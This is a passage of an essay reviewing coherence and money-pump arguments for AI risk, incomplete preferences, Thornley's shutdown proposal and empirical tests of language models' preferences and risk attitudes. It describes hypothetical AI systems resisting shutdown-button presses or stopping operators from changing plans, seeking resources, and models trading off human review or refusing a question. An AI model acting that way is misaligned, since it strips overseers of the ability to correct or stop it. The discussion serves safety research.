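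Their simplest example is a machine that could move to any room at every step but always stays where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, staying there is optimal only if the kitchen is at least as valuable as every other room. The same is true of any room it starts in, so its behaviour is optimal from every starting point only if all the rooms are equally valuable.

The result answers the common complaint that coherence arguments matter only if someone actually runs a money pump, but it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that rewards depend only on the final state. If the machine could also earn rewards along the way, every policy would be optimal for some set of rewards. It also assumes there is no uncertainty, and Wentworth and Lorell say that uncertainty about the current state would completely destroy the proof. Without probabilities, the theorem supports at most a consistent ranking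 of final states, and can't support independence or continuity, which are axioms about lotteries.

Even that ranking depends on how one interprets the machine's choices. Wentworth and Lorell treat them as revealed preferences, so on their view a machine that stays in whichever room it starts in, kitchen or hall, must value the two equally. But a machine might stay put because it neither prefers one room to the other nor regards them as equally good. It would then violate completeness, but it would not give up anything it preferred by staying.

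## Can a system with gaps in its preferences avoid sure losses?

An agent can lack a preference between two options without regarding them as equally good, which violates the completeness axiom. If it did regard them as equally good, a small improvement to one should make it prefer that one, yet the agent may still have no preference after the improvement. The axiom can seem too obvious to need an argument because an agent faced with two options has to do something, and reliably choosing neither over the other looks like indifference.

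### A gap is not a tie

Imagine a woman who can't decide between a flat near her parents and a flat near her work, each at £900 a month. If she were indifferent, any small advantage would decide it, just as someone indifferent between two £10 notes will take whichever comes with an extra penny. But when the rent on the flat near her parents drops by £5, she still can't decide. She has a preference gap between the two flats, meaning that she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

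An agent is indifferent between *X* and *Y* if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq X$. It has a gap between them, written $X \parallel Y$, if neither holds. A practical test is to improve one option slightly, which always breaks indifference but may leave a gap.

The same pattern could appear in an AI system that scores computer programs for speed and readability. It prefers one program to another only if the program is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Otherwise, it picks at random. Suppose program *A* scores 8 for speed and 3 for readability, *A⁻* scores 7 and 3, and *B* scores 4 and 9. The system always picks *A* over *A⁻*, but it picks at random between *B* and either of them. No utility function fits these choices. If random choice meant equal utility, *B* would have the same utility as both *A* and *A⁻*, so *A* and *A⁻* would have equal utility, which contradicts the system's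 preference for *A*.

Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that gaps in preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life. They complain that orthodox decision theory classes people with such gaps as irrational and gives them no advice.

### Two permissible trades

The standard money pump against gaps needs only two trades. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested it, and Gustafsson took it up. Let *A* be a lease on the flat near the woman's parents at £900, *A⁻* a lease on the same flat at £905, and *B* a lease on the flat near her work. She prefers *A* to *A⁻* and has a gap between *B* and each of the other two.

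She starts with *A*, and a letting agent offers to swap it for *B*. She doesn't prefer *A* to *B*, so she may accept. The agent then offers to swap *B* for *A⁻*. She doesn't prefer *B* to *A⁻* either, so she may accept again. She is now back in her original flat and paying £5 a month more, although she knew about both offers from the beginning.

In the pump against cyclic preferences, the dean's victim had to accept each swap because she preferred the new contract every time. The flat-hunter's preferences permit both trades, but she could also refuse the first and keep *A*, or refuse the second and keep *B*, without going against any preference. Decision theorists call a pump "forcing" if the agent's preferences compel every step, so the flat-hunter's pump is not forcing.

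It can still do harm, though. If she tosses a coin over each offer, she has a one in four chance of making both trades, and a letting agent who kept coming back could leave her much worse off. An agent with gaps needs a better way than coin-tossing to settle choices that its preferences leave open.

### Remembering what one has refused

Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. The flat-hunter may still swap *A* for *B*, but she has then turned down *A*. Because *A⁻* is worse than *A*, she refuses the second swap and keeps *B*. She never preferred *A⁻* to *B*, so the policy doesn't make her give up anything she wanted.

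The policy will not force an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what it will be offered, and it can reason backwards from its later choices. Thornley's defence assumes exactly these three things. Suppose the agent has turned down *A* and must now choose between *B* and *C*. It prefers *B* to *C*, but the policy rules out *B* because *B* is worse than *A*. By transitivity, *C* is also worse than *A*. An agent that foresaw this choice would not have turned down *A*, since both remaining options are worse.

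Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea into a general decision rule and proves results about it. The agent compares whole plans and rejects those that its present preferences rule out. It then picks any remaining plan that was not strictly worse than another remaining plan from an earlier standpoint. This last condition only decides between plans that the agent's present preferences leave tied or unranked, so the agent never chooses against its preferences.

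The theorems cover decision problems with finitely many plans, and agents with precise credences. They also require that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which every step is at least a weak preference and one step is strict. Transitive preferences meet this condition, and so do some intransitive ones. When outcomes are certain, such an agent can't be forced into a sure loss even if it never looks ahead. If it does look ahead, Petersen's rule also keeps it out of losses that its preferences merely permit. This holds under uncertainty too for an agent that makes a fresh plan at every step, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen doesn't need this proviso for an agent that reasons backwards from its own later choices. He also shows that backward reasoning can fail to prevent such losses without the extra condition,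 which refers to the agent's earlier standpoints.

To avoid sure losses this way, the flat-hunter has to remember *A* for as long as anyone might offer her something worse, though she can forget any refused option that was worse than another refused option. An AI system that starts each task with no record of the last one, or that runs as many copies with separate histories, could swap *A* for *B* in one session and *B* for *A⁻* in another. Thornley can fairly blame such a loss on the missing record rather than the preferences. But a developer who wants to prevent these losses may not care about the distinction, and complete, stable preferences would prevent them without any record.

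### Is the refused option a bygone?

Gustafsson's defence of the pump again relies on decision-tree separability, under which an agent ignores options it can no longer reach. When the letting agent makes the second offer, the £900 lease is gone. Someone who had never held that lease could permissibly take either *B* or *A⁻*, so the flat-hunter may too. Her preferences therefore allow her to reach a sure loss through steps that are each permissible, which is supposed to show that something is wrong with those preferences.

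The principle is harder to defend here than it was for independence. Buchak's cautious agent can stick to its plan only by refusing a swap that it prefers at the moment of choice, which gives Gustafsson grounds to call it irrational. The flat-hunter has no such preference to override, but she has to choose somehow. If she may toss a coin, it is hard to see why she may not consult her records instead. A program that followed the rule would avoid the loss even if Gustafsson is right about rationality.

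### A contract that fills the gaps

Wentworth once held that a system with gaps need not be exploitable or follow a dominated strategy. He has since changed his mind, and Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such a system gains by committing in advance to fill its gaps. They picture it as a committee in which every member has a veto. In their example John and David share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both prefer it. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

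| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. Suppose that over 100 evenings they start with mushroom on 20 and can swap it for anchovy, and start with anchovy on the other 80 and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes every swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes every swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so nothing changes. Dropping both vetoes would lower David's total utility from 260 to 220.

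A lottery solves the problem. Before the first evening, John gives up his veto with certainty, and David gives up his with probability 1/4. On average they still eat anchovy on 80 evenings, but on the other 20 they eat pepperoni instead of mushroom. John's expected total rises from 120 to 140, and David's from 260 to 280.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that some lottery of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and a third. Filling the gap makes the outcome better by the agent's original preferences, so an agent that can bind or modify itself has a reason to fill it. They argue that once no such gaps remain, a utility function fits the preferences. They present the argument as an informal sketch and acknowledge its weak points. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract,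 and the lottery may not suit both if they expect different offers.

In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the veto, rather than the gap, causes the loss. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which an agent never makes a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good by every member's utilities and better by at least one member's. If John and David hold mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they make at least the first swap, because keeping mushroom is worse for both than ending with pepperoni. They can then stop at anchovy, which David likes best of the three, or go on to pepperoni, and either way they avoid the loss without a contract. If they can't see the later offer coming, they won't know what they missed, so the loss gives them no reason to change.

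This leaves out an agent that expects offers of various kinds but doesn't know which will come, like the pair planning its 100 evenings. But for such an agent, the lottery is just another plan. If it can choose between randomised plans, a rule that compares whole plans will lead it to the lottery or something just as good, and the agent won't need to change its preferences first.

Wentworth and Lorell can also appeal to a designer, or a training process, that looks ahead on behalf of a short-sighted system. Thornley grants that this might fill the gaps, but points out that it differs from the traditional argument, in which the agent itself realises that only expected-utility maximisation avoids dominated strategies. Filling the gaps also doesn't always benefit the designer. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, choosing *A* forfeits a later offer of an improved *A*, and in the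 other, choosing *B* forfeits a later offer of an improved *B*. A short-sighted agent that chooses *A* with probability *p* misses an improvement with probability 0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5. Committing the agent to *A* or to *B* changes *p* but leaves this probability at 0.5.

### Does the rule fill the gaps anyway?

Someone else in the same discussion suspected that the rule completes an agent's preferences little by little. Once the flat-hunter has given up *A* for *B*, she will refuse to swap *B* for *A⁻*, just as she would if she preferred *B* to *A⁻*. Further refusals add similar constraints. Thornley answered that her preferences would become complete only after she had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

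Petersen calls this the trammelling concern, and he responds mainly by distinguishing what an agent may choose from what it does choose. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away. Once the mule starts walking, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it was still free to go either way. Petersen argues that if an agent knows the structure of its decisions in advance, the rule never removes options that were acceptable at the start.

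He proves theorems for some cases in which the agent doesn't foresee the decisions it will face. If no new outcomes become available, its choice between the outcomes it initially found acceptable stays arbitrary. If new outcomes do become available, the rule can settle some gaps, but only up to a limit. Suppose that an agent can rank seaside holidays against each other and mountain holidays against each other, but can't rank any seaside holiday against a mountain one. However many choices it faces, the rule won't settle its choice between the best seaside holiday and the best mountain holiday. The theorem assumes that chance plays no part and that comparability is transitive, so that if *X* is comparable with *Y* and *Y* with *Z*, then *X* is comparable with *Z*. The system that scores programs breaks the second assumption. A program that scored 8 and 9 would be better than both *A* and *B*,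 and so comparable with each, although *A* and *B* are not comparable with each other.

The distinction between permitted and actual choices also bears on a disagreement between Bales and Thornley. Bales wants to model how advanced AI will behave, and he suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose. He takes Thornley to be asking whether such AI will actually decide by maximising expected utility. Bales doesn't argue for his suspicion, but the mathematics of trade-offs can be used to support it. If the program-scoring system can randomise between plans, then any plan it can't improve on one score without losing on the other maximises some weighted average of the two scores. Someone who watched the system carry out that plan could describe it as an expected-utility maximiser with those weights.

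But Bales also defines preferences as dispositions to choose, and a single plan reveals only some of these. If the system started again with the same options, it might settle on a plan that fits quite different weights. As Petersen notes in the discussion of his post, an agent that picks *B* over both *A* and an improved *A* may pick the improved *A* next time, so its first choice doesn't reveal a strict preference. Nor is the agent indifferent between *A* and *B*, since it would then always pick the improved *A* over *B*. Thornley is therefore right that no single utility function describes all of such a system's dispositions to choose. Bales's suspicion seems more plausible as a claim about one long-running system that has already settled on a plan.

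### Building gaps in on purpose

Thornley wants developers to train gaps into AI systems' preferences to solve what he calls the shutdown problem. The problem is to build a system that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. He has proved, roughly, that a system will try to prevent the press if it prefers the button unpressed and to cause it if it prefers the button pressed, and that a system discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

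The theorems assume completeness, which means that a system either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. A system that runs an online shop might be exactly indifferent between making £1,000 before a shutdown at noon and making £1,500 before a shutdown at six. An extra £50 order in the afternoon would then make it prefer the later shutdown and give it a reason to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. If it instead had a gap in its preferences between any two histories with different shutdown times, the extra £50 would not make it prefer either one. It would still prefer more profit to less for any given shutdown time, so it would remain useful.

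A preference gap between guaranteed outcomes isn't enough, because tampering with the button changes probabilities. Petersen explains that Thornley adds a principle under which, roughly, the system does not mind shifting probability between histories that differ in when it shuts down. Such a system has no reason to give anything up for a lower chance of shutdown. However, how agents with preference gaps should rank gambles is disputed. For example, a coin toss might put *A* in one of two closed boxes and *B* in the other, after which somebody adds a pound to the left-hand box. Whichever way the coin fell, the agent has no preference between the actual contents of the two boxes, but the left-hand box offers the same chances of slightly better prizes. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that a rational agent must prefer the left-hand box.

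Wentworth doubts that Petersen's results help with shutdown. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he objects that the agent might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, then stop its operators from changing that, even though the opposite plan was also permissible at the start. Petersen replies that the permissibility of both plans shows which shifts of probability the agent doesn't mind, and that other parts of Thornley's proposal have to prevent the tampering. He agrees that a preference gap alone does not make a system safe to shut down, and he had not yet characterised an agent that meets all the requirements. His theorems therefore remove an objection to the proposal but do not show that it works.

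Thornley also concedes that an agent has no evident reason to keep a gap in its preferences, which he calls a serious limitation. An agent that prefers *X* to *Y* has a reason to resist reversing that preference, because after the reversal it would choose the option it now considers worse. But if it has a gap between *X* and *Y*, acquiring a preference for *X* would not lead it to do anything it now considers worse. He planned to explore whether filling one gap would distort the agent's choices elsewhere, and whether training could make it value its current pattern of preferences for its own sake.

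*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (December 2025) gives Thornley's design less support than its title's claim about incomplete preferences suggests. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon study a robot that tries to satisfy a human's preferences and has to learn them from her choices. It can act at once, do nothing or defer to her. They prove that when the human makes mistakes, the robot will defer to her only if it is uncertain about what she wants. In 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from, a robot that relied on a single best estimate never deferred.

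The incomplete preferences in this model belong to the human. If the robot's designers force her to choose between answers she can't compare, she may choose differently on different days, and the robot will treat her inconsistency as error. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot must be able to represent the gaps in her preferences. This requirement concerns how AI systems learn, and it doesn't require a system to have a gap in its own preferences about when it shuts down. Their solution to the shutdown problem instead gives up continuity, by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task.

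### What the argument for risk loses

A system with gaps in its preferences is not an expected-utility maximiser, even if it avoids sure losses. The coherence argument therefore needs a reason to think that capable systems will have no gaps, and the money pump doesn't provide one, at least for systems that keep track of what they have refused. This also weakens the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Bales notes that mathematicians have built models of choice without completeness or continuity, and a defender of the coherence argument could adopt one of these. He warns, however, that such models may constrain behaviour too little to be informative.

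A system with gaps in its preferences can still be dangerous. The program-scoring system can't compare speed with readability, but it would prefer more computing power if that let it do better on both. A machine with a gap between making paperclips and making staples could still want all the steel it can get. Resources help with most goals, so they will often improve an outcome by every standard the system has, and a gap between those standards then won't stop the system from seeking them. Gaps reduce the danger only if they are in the right places, such as between different shutdown times, and stay there.

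A defender of the risk argument can also accept that a system with gaps can be competent and still expect capable systems to have few gaps. For any capable system that has gaps and follows a rule like Petersen's, there may be an equally capable one without gaps that needs no such rule and may be simpler to build. If so, developers and training processes could produce systems with complete preferences even if gaps don't make a system vulnerable to money pumps.

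## Will advanced AI systems have consistent preferences?

A system might turn out consistent because of how people build it, even if gaps in its preferences would do it no harm. Bales's premise that advanced AI will not be exploitable is a prediction of this kind. Its support comes from how developers make AI systems, and decision theory alone can't settle it.

Bales sets out the case in terms of the effort developers put into making AI systems competent. They keep and improve the systems that do well and abandon the rest, and they are likely to use AI to speed this up, for instance to generate training data. If being exploitable makes a system worse at its job, this effort should tend to remove the weakness. For example, if a purchasing system paid fees to switch from supplier X to Y, from Y to Z and from Z back to X, the losses would show up in the accounts, and somebody would fix or replace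 the system.

Yudkowsky's Arbital entry *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues that a system can come to appear coherent without anyone involved knowing the axioms, as long as programmers, a training process or the system itself acts to reduce particular losses. For example, a system that learns from rewards would receive less reward whenever it wasted money, so training would weaken the wasteful habit.

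### What people could predict in advance

Yudkowsky illustrates why limited computation rules out perfect consistency. Suppose *A* is a theorem that a system hasn't proved yet, and *B* is a lemma that would help prove it. Asked how likely *A* is, the system answers 40 per cent. When it is later asked about *A* and *B* together, the mention of *B* suggests a proof, and it answers 60 per cent. A conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts, so the answers conflict, even though the system has received no new evidence from outside.

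He claims that people will not be able to predict any specific large violation. If a violation is simple enough for people to foresee, an advanced system can find it too. If it is large enough for people to care about, it harms the system enough to justify removing the violation.

Arbital also lists ways this could fail. A harmless inconsistency might survive because removing it brings no benefit. A powerful system might also never undergo the broad optimisation that the argument assumes if somebody built it by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of computing power and prevented it from improving itself. Yudkowsky therefore advises against making safety depend on advanced AI being consistent.

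The system's advantage over people in what it can work out is also smaller than it seems. Researchers can ask thousands of fresh copies of a model the same question in different wordings and compare the answers. A single copy in the middle of a task has only its own answer, so it may lack the information to find a flaw that its developers know well. The developers could remove the flaw, but would do so only if they thought it worth the expense.

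### The price of full consistency

Bales doubts that making an AI system's preferences consistent would always be worth the effort. He points out that company boards face ruthless competition and yet often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans *Z*, *X*, *Y*, Bob ranks them *X*, *Y*, *Z* and Carol ranks them *Y*, *Z*, *X*, the board prefers *X* to *Y*, *Y* to *Z* and *Z* to *X*, each by two votes to one. Such boards survive, presumably because the cycles rarely cause trouble or because voting has other benefits. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms of expected-utility theory. More intelligent agents may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. He regards these observations as only suggestive.

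Bales's main argument weighs the benefits of consistent preferences against the effort of achieving them. An inconsistency does damage only if it leads to actual losses, and an exploiter has to know about it, want to use it and control the relevant goods. If an AI system has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. Most real exploitation works through fraud, threats or better information, and consistent preferences don't protect against these. The developers of a trading system might therefore do better to improve its understanding of the stock market. Bales grants that ordinary events can present a damaging series of choices without any exploiter, but he thinks this justifies only a limited immunity to such losses.

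Maximising expected utility can also require too much computation. An agent that keeps track of 100 independent yes-or-no facts faces 2<sup>100</sup> possible states of the world, more than 10<sup>30</sup>, and can't go through them one by one to work out an expected utility. The same difficulty applies to a system that merely behaves *as if* it maximised expected utility, because it would have to solve the same problem somehow to always make the right choice. Bales thinks this objection has force but isn't decisive. A system can describe the world more coarsely or approximate the answer, and expected-utility theory may still be a good model of what it does.

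An inconsistent AI may not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*, and it designs a successor that prefers *A* to *C*. The successor will pay to move from *C* to *A*. Because the designer prefers *C*, it will see the successor as paying for a worse outcome.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity probably outweigh its benefits. He suggests a weaker premise, that development pushes AI systems towards consistency, especially in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. This is much more plausible, but it leaves the argument for catastrophe incomplete. A chance to take control from people is unlikely to come up often in training, if at all, so training would have done little to shape how a system acts when it gets one. The system might still act consistently then, but we can't infer that from the weaker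 premise.

### Where a pressure towards consistency leads

Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, argues that inconsistent preferences create pressure to become consistent. She imagines an assistant that wants its user to have a gym membership, a better membership and more money, but weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, and so gives money away for nothing. Since it prefers money to nothing, it has a reason to change its policy. An observer might be able to invent a utility function that fits everything the assistant did, but its preferences would still conflict. Grace compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea and is likely to drive off once they settle the argument.

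The pressure changes a system only under certain conditions, which Grace lists on the AI Impacts page. The system has to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough chance of loss to make fixing it a priority, treat that loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. A chatbot that can't modify itself fails the last condition, so the pressure can change it only through its developers.

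Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward consistency is. She observes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans consistent, as their answers to Allais's choices show. Software might be much easier to repair, so the comparison with humans doesn't settle how consistent AI systems will become. Her argument therefore supports a direction of change, but not a prediction of how far or how fast it will go.

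Grace guesses that a system that becomes more consistent will usually resemble the original with less internal conflict. If it was indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, it will more probably settle on a price of twelve than develop an unrelated desire, such as riding a dolphin. It would also waste less effort working against itself, like two people who stop taking turns to drive towards different places. Grace infers that growing consistency tends to make a system pursue its goals more forcefully, which she thinks increases risk at least weakly.

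Avoiding losses doesn't determine which goals a system will have. Suppose a system would rather act at once than ask its user, rather ask its user than hand the job to a person, and rather hand over the job than act at once. Reversing any one of these preferences would remove the cycle and stop the losses equally well, but each reversal puts a different option first. Developers who noticed the cycle would choose the order they wanted, but a process that responded only to losses could settle on any of the three. It could therefore produce a goal that nobody intended, though the pressure to avoid losses doesn't favour harmful goals over harmless ones.

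### How well a utility function fits

Researchers can already test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have consistent preferences. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". According to the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, they asked about each sampled pair 20 times, ten times in each order, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

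They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility $\mu_x$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_x$, chosen to match the models' answers as closely as possible. The predicted probability that a model picks *x* over *y* is

$$\Phi(d/s), \quad \text{where } d=\mu_x-\mu_y \text{ and } s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2.$$

Here *d* is the difference in average utility, *s* measures how much that difference varies from one answer to the next, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns their ratio into a probability. The score is the share of comparisons left out of the fitting for which the utilities predict the more frequent answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 92.0 per cent, against 50.3 per cent for random answers. Scores rose with general ability, as measured by the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. In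 more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes.

Newer models give similar results. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes the same kind of test on seven of them, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. They scored 94.4 per cent on average. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored 93.6 per cent, so a good fit no longer requires a very large model.

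A good fit is still much weaker than satisfying the axioms. Suppose a model ranks five outcomes from *A* down to *E* and follows this ranking in all ten possible pairs except one, where it picks *E* over *A*. The ranking predicts 90 per cent of its choices, yet a dealer can charge the model for swapping *A* for *E*, *E* for *D*, and *D* for *A*. With 500 outcomes and a single reversal between the best and the worst, the ranking would predict more than 99.99 per cent of choices and only about one triple in 40,000 would form a cycle, but the same money pump would work.

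The variances can also hide a preference gap. A model might, like the system that scores programs, always pick *A* over a slightly worse *A⁻* but split evenly between *B* and either of them. If *A* and *A⁻* have average utilities of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 0.1, and *B* has an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 10, the formula predicts that the model will pick *A* over *A⁻* almost always, *A* over *B* 52 per cent of the time, and *A⁻* over *B* 48 per cent of the time. These predictions fit the model's choices almost perfectly, although the model violates completeness. Mazeika and colleagues use decisiveness as a rough measure of completeness, but an even split lowers decisiveness whether it comes from a preference gap or from indifference.

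They also checked whether the utilities predict freely worded answers, for instance about which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities reflect more than the forced-choice format, but it doesn't show that the models would act on them.

### Answers that shift with the question

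Studies that use questionnaires find less consistency. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes how models' answers to political and personality questionnaires changed with the language of the prompt, the response format and the order of the questions. The utilities in *Utility Engineering*, by contrast, remained consistent under rewording and translation into seven languages. The difference in method may explain part of the disagreement, since a fit based on thousands of repeated comparisons can average out variation that shows up in a single questionnaire.

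*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares models' stated preferences with their revealed preferences, though "revealed" here means only what they choose in specific written scenarios, including ones about risk and fairness. Some variants change only the framing, such as by describing the same medical programme in terms of lives saved or lives lost. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), which reviews this kind of work, reports that a 2025 study directly comparing stated and revealed preferences found that they diverge substantially.

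*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) examined trade-offs involving things that might matter to an AI system, such as shutdown, deletion or the loss of computing hardware. The study counted a model's preferences as coherent if its choices adapted to the stakes or switched at a threshold. Only 5 of 48 combinations passed, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. A model can thus rank hundreds of outcomes fairly consistently without trading them off at a stable rate.

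Expected-utility theory needs such rates because it requires the sizes of differences in utility as well as their order. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, use prices to test whether models' estimates fit together. If a model estimates that someone would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, it should also estimate that the person would accept £10 to swap the lamp for the clock. They conclude that no single utility function faithfully summarises the models' answers. However, the models were estimating what a person wants, so the result concerns how reliably they judge preferences and bears only indirectly on any preferences of their own.

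### Attitudes to risk

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, asked nine models to choose between gambles and sure amounts. Their basic gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing at even odds, and the sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens. They estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it switches away from the gamble. A risk-neutral model, which maximises the expected number of tokens, switches at about 10, but its estimated certainty equivalent is near 9.5 because the offers rose in whole tokens.

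To test stability, they repeated each choice 50 times and varied the order of the options, the answer format and the layout. Across five generations of OpenAI models, answers generally became steadier and closer to risk-neutral. The full-sized models' certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Four leading models also faced 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences that should have made no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.459 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as more stable than the others, but on its measures a higher number means less stability.)

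The researchers also compared older and newer models from seven families across 21 settings, ranging from plain token games to decisions about medicine or pensions. The setting changed GPT-4o's choices in 10 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13, but changed their successors' choices in only one, an investment decision. The older models could usually calculate the expected value, but they more often chose against it because of the story, while newer models more often based their choice on the calculation alone. Mikaelson and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not show what produced its choice.

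This is evidence that some models are becoming more consistent, but it doesn't show that they are doing so by learning to avoid exploitation. A model that always multiplies payoffs by probabilities will also give the same answer however the question is worded. The trend also doesn't hold everywhere. In one scenario, models chose between a guaranteed number of decisions in every 100 that they could make without human review and a gamble that would set that number at either 80 or 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 because the gamble's average was 45. Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14, arguing that its independence was not something to maximise. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer this question 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent of the time when the guaranteed option came first.

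Opus 5 can be cautious and still maximise expected utility, since utility need not increase in proportion to the quantity on offer. The same is true of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was risk-neutral about gambles worth $10 on average but gave up about 8 per cent of the expected value for certainty when the average was $10 million.

The basic gamble also can't be used to distinguish expected utility from its rivals. An agent whose utility is the square root of its tokens values the gamble at 5 sure tokens. Buchak's cautious agent gives it the same value if its utility equals its tokens and *r(p)* = *p*², because 0.5² × 20 = 5, even though this agent violates independence and the first satisfies it. Distinguishing the two requires a wider range of gambles, and Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that using only even odds is a limitation.

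They also warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does when it acts on its own. They asked each question in a fresh conversation, whereas the offers in a money pump come one after another. A model whose separate answers form a cycle might still refuse the last trade if it can see the earlier ones. A model might also answer every separate question consistently but lose track of its trades during a long task.

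## Does calling a system an expected-utility maximiser predict what it will do?

The third premise in Bales's version of the coherence argument is that knowing an AI system maximises expected utility would help people predict its behaviour. Bales rejects this premise as it stands, because any behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function.

### A utility function for every behaviour

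The observation is an old one, but the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah turned it against the coherence argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He starts from a system's policy, a full specification of what it would do after any possible history of the world so far. Call the policy π. Now score each complete history *H*, from beginning to end:

$$U(H)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the system acts as } \pi \text{ prescribes throughout } H\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

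A system that follows π is certain to get 1, and no alternative scores higher. It therefore maximises expected utility, whatever π is and whatever probabilities it assigns. (Shah awards a point at each step instead. That version has a loophole if somebody can switch the system off, because departing from π once to prevent the shutdown could earn more points later. Scoring whole histories closes it.)

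Suppose a random number generator drives the motors of the robot that only twitches. Shah's construction covers the twitches the robot has made and what it would do in situations that never arise. If the generator's output counts as part of the history, *U* gives 1 to every history in which the robot twitches as that output directs.

A money pump cannot exploit this robot. Suppose a dealer places a button under its arm, and each press gives him a coin from the robot's tray. The arm hits the button until the tray is empty. By its own preferences the robot has lost nothing, because the history in which it twitches on cue and loses every coin has a utility of 1, even though an onlooker would say that the dealer had cheated it.

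Bales shows that the same move works for an agent that seems to have cyclic preferences. The agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. But its utilities may depend on the time, in which case its preferences need not contain a cycle. It could prefer a banana to an apple at the first trade, a carrot to a banana at the second, and an apple to a carrot at the third.

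Saying only that a system maximises expected utility therefore rules out no behaviour, so the argument from consistency to danger fails at an early step. In Grace's (2021) reconstruction, that argument concludes that highly intelligent goal-directed agents are dangerous. But if even a twitching robot maximises expected utility, doing so can't be enough to make a system goal-directed.

The objection does not show that realistic systems have utility functions like the robot's. If a delivery robot reaches the right address all week, we have little reason to think it values that exact series of wheel turns. Shah argues only against the claim that intelligence alone implies goal-directedness, not against the separate claim that humans are likely to build goal-directed agents. In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound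 but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

### States of the world and whole histories

Shah's construction works because it treats whole histories as the outcomes. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, considers a narrower definition in which outcomes are states of the world, or snapshots of everything at a single moment.

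The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences held at one time, and most of those preferences are hypothetical. The argument about AI concerns behaviour that people observe over a period, so somebody has to say what consistency over time would mean. If outcomes are states, Ngo suggests, a consistent agent gives each state *s* a fixed value *u(s)* and always takes the action with the best expected consequences. The total value of being in *s* is then

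$$V(s)=u(s)+\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where *P(s′ | s, a)* is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*.

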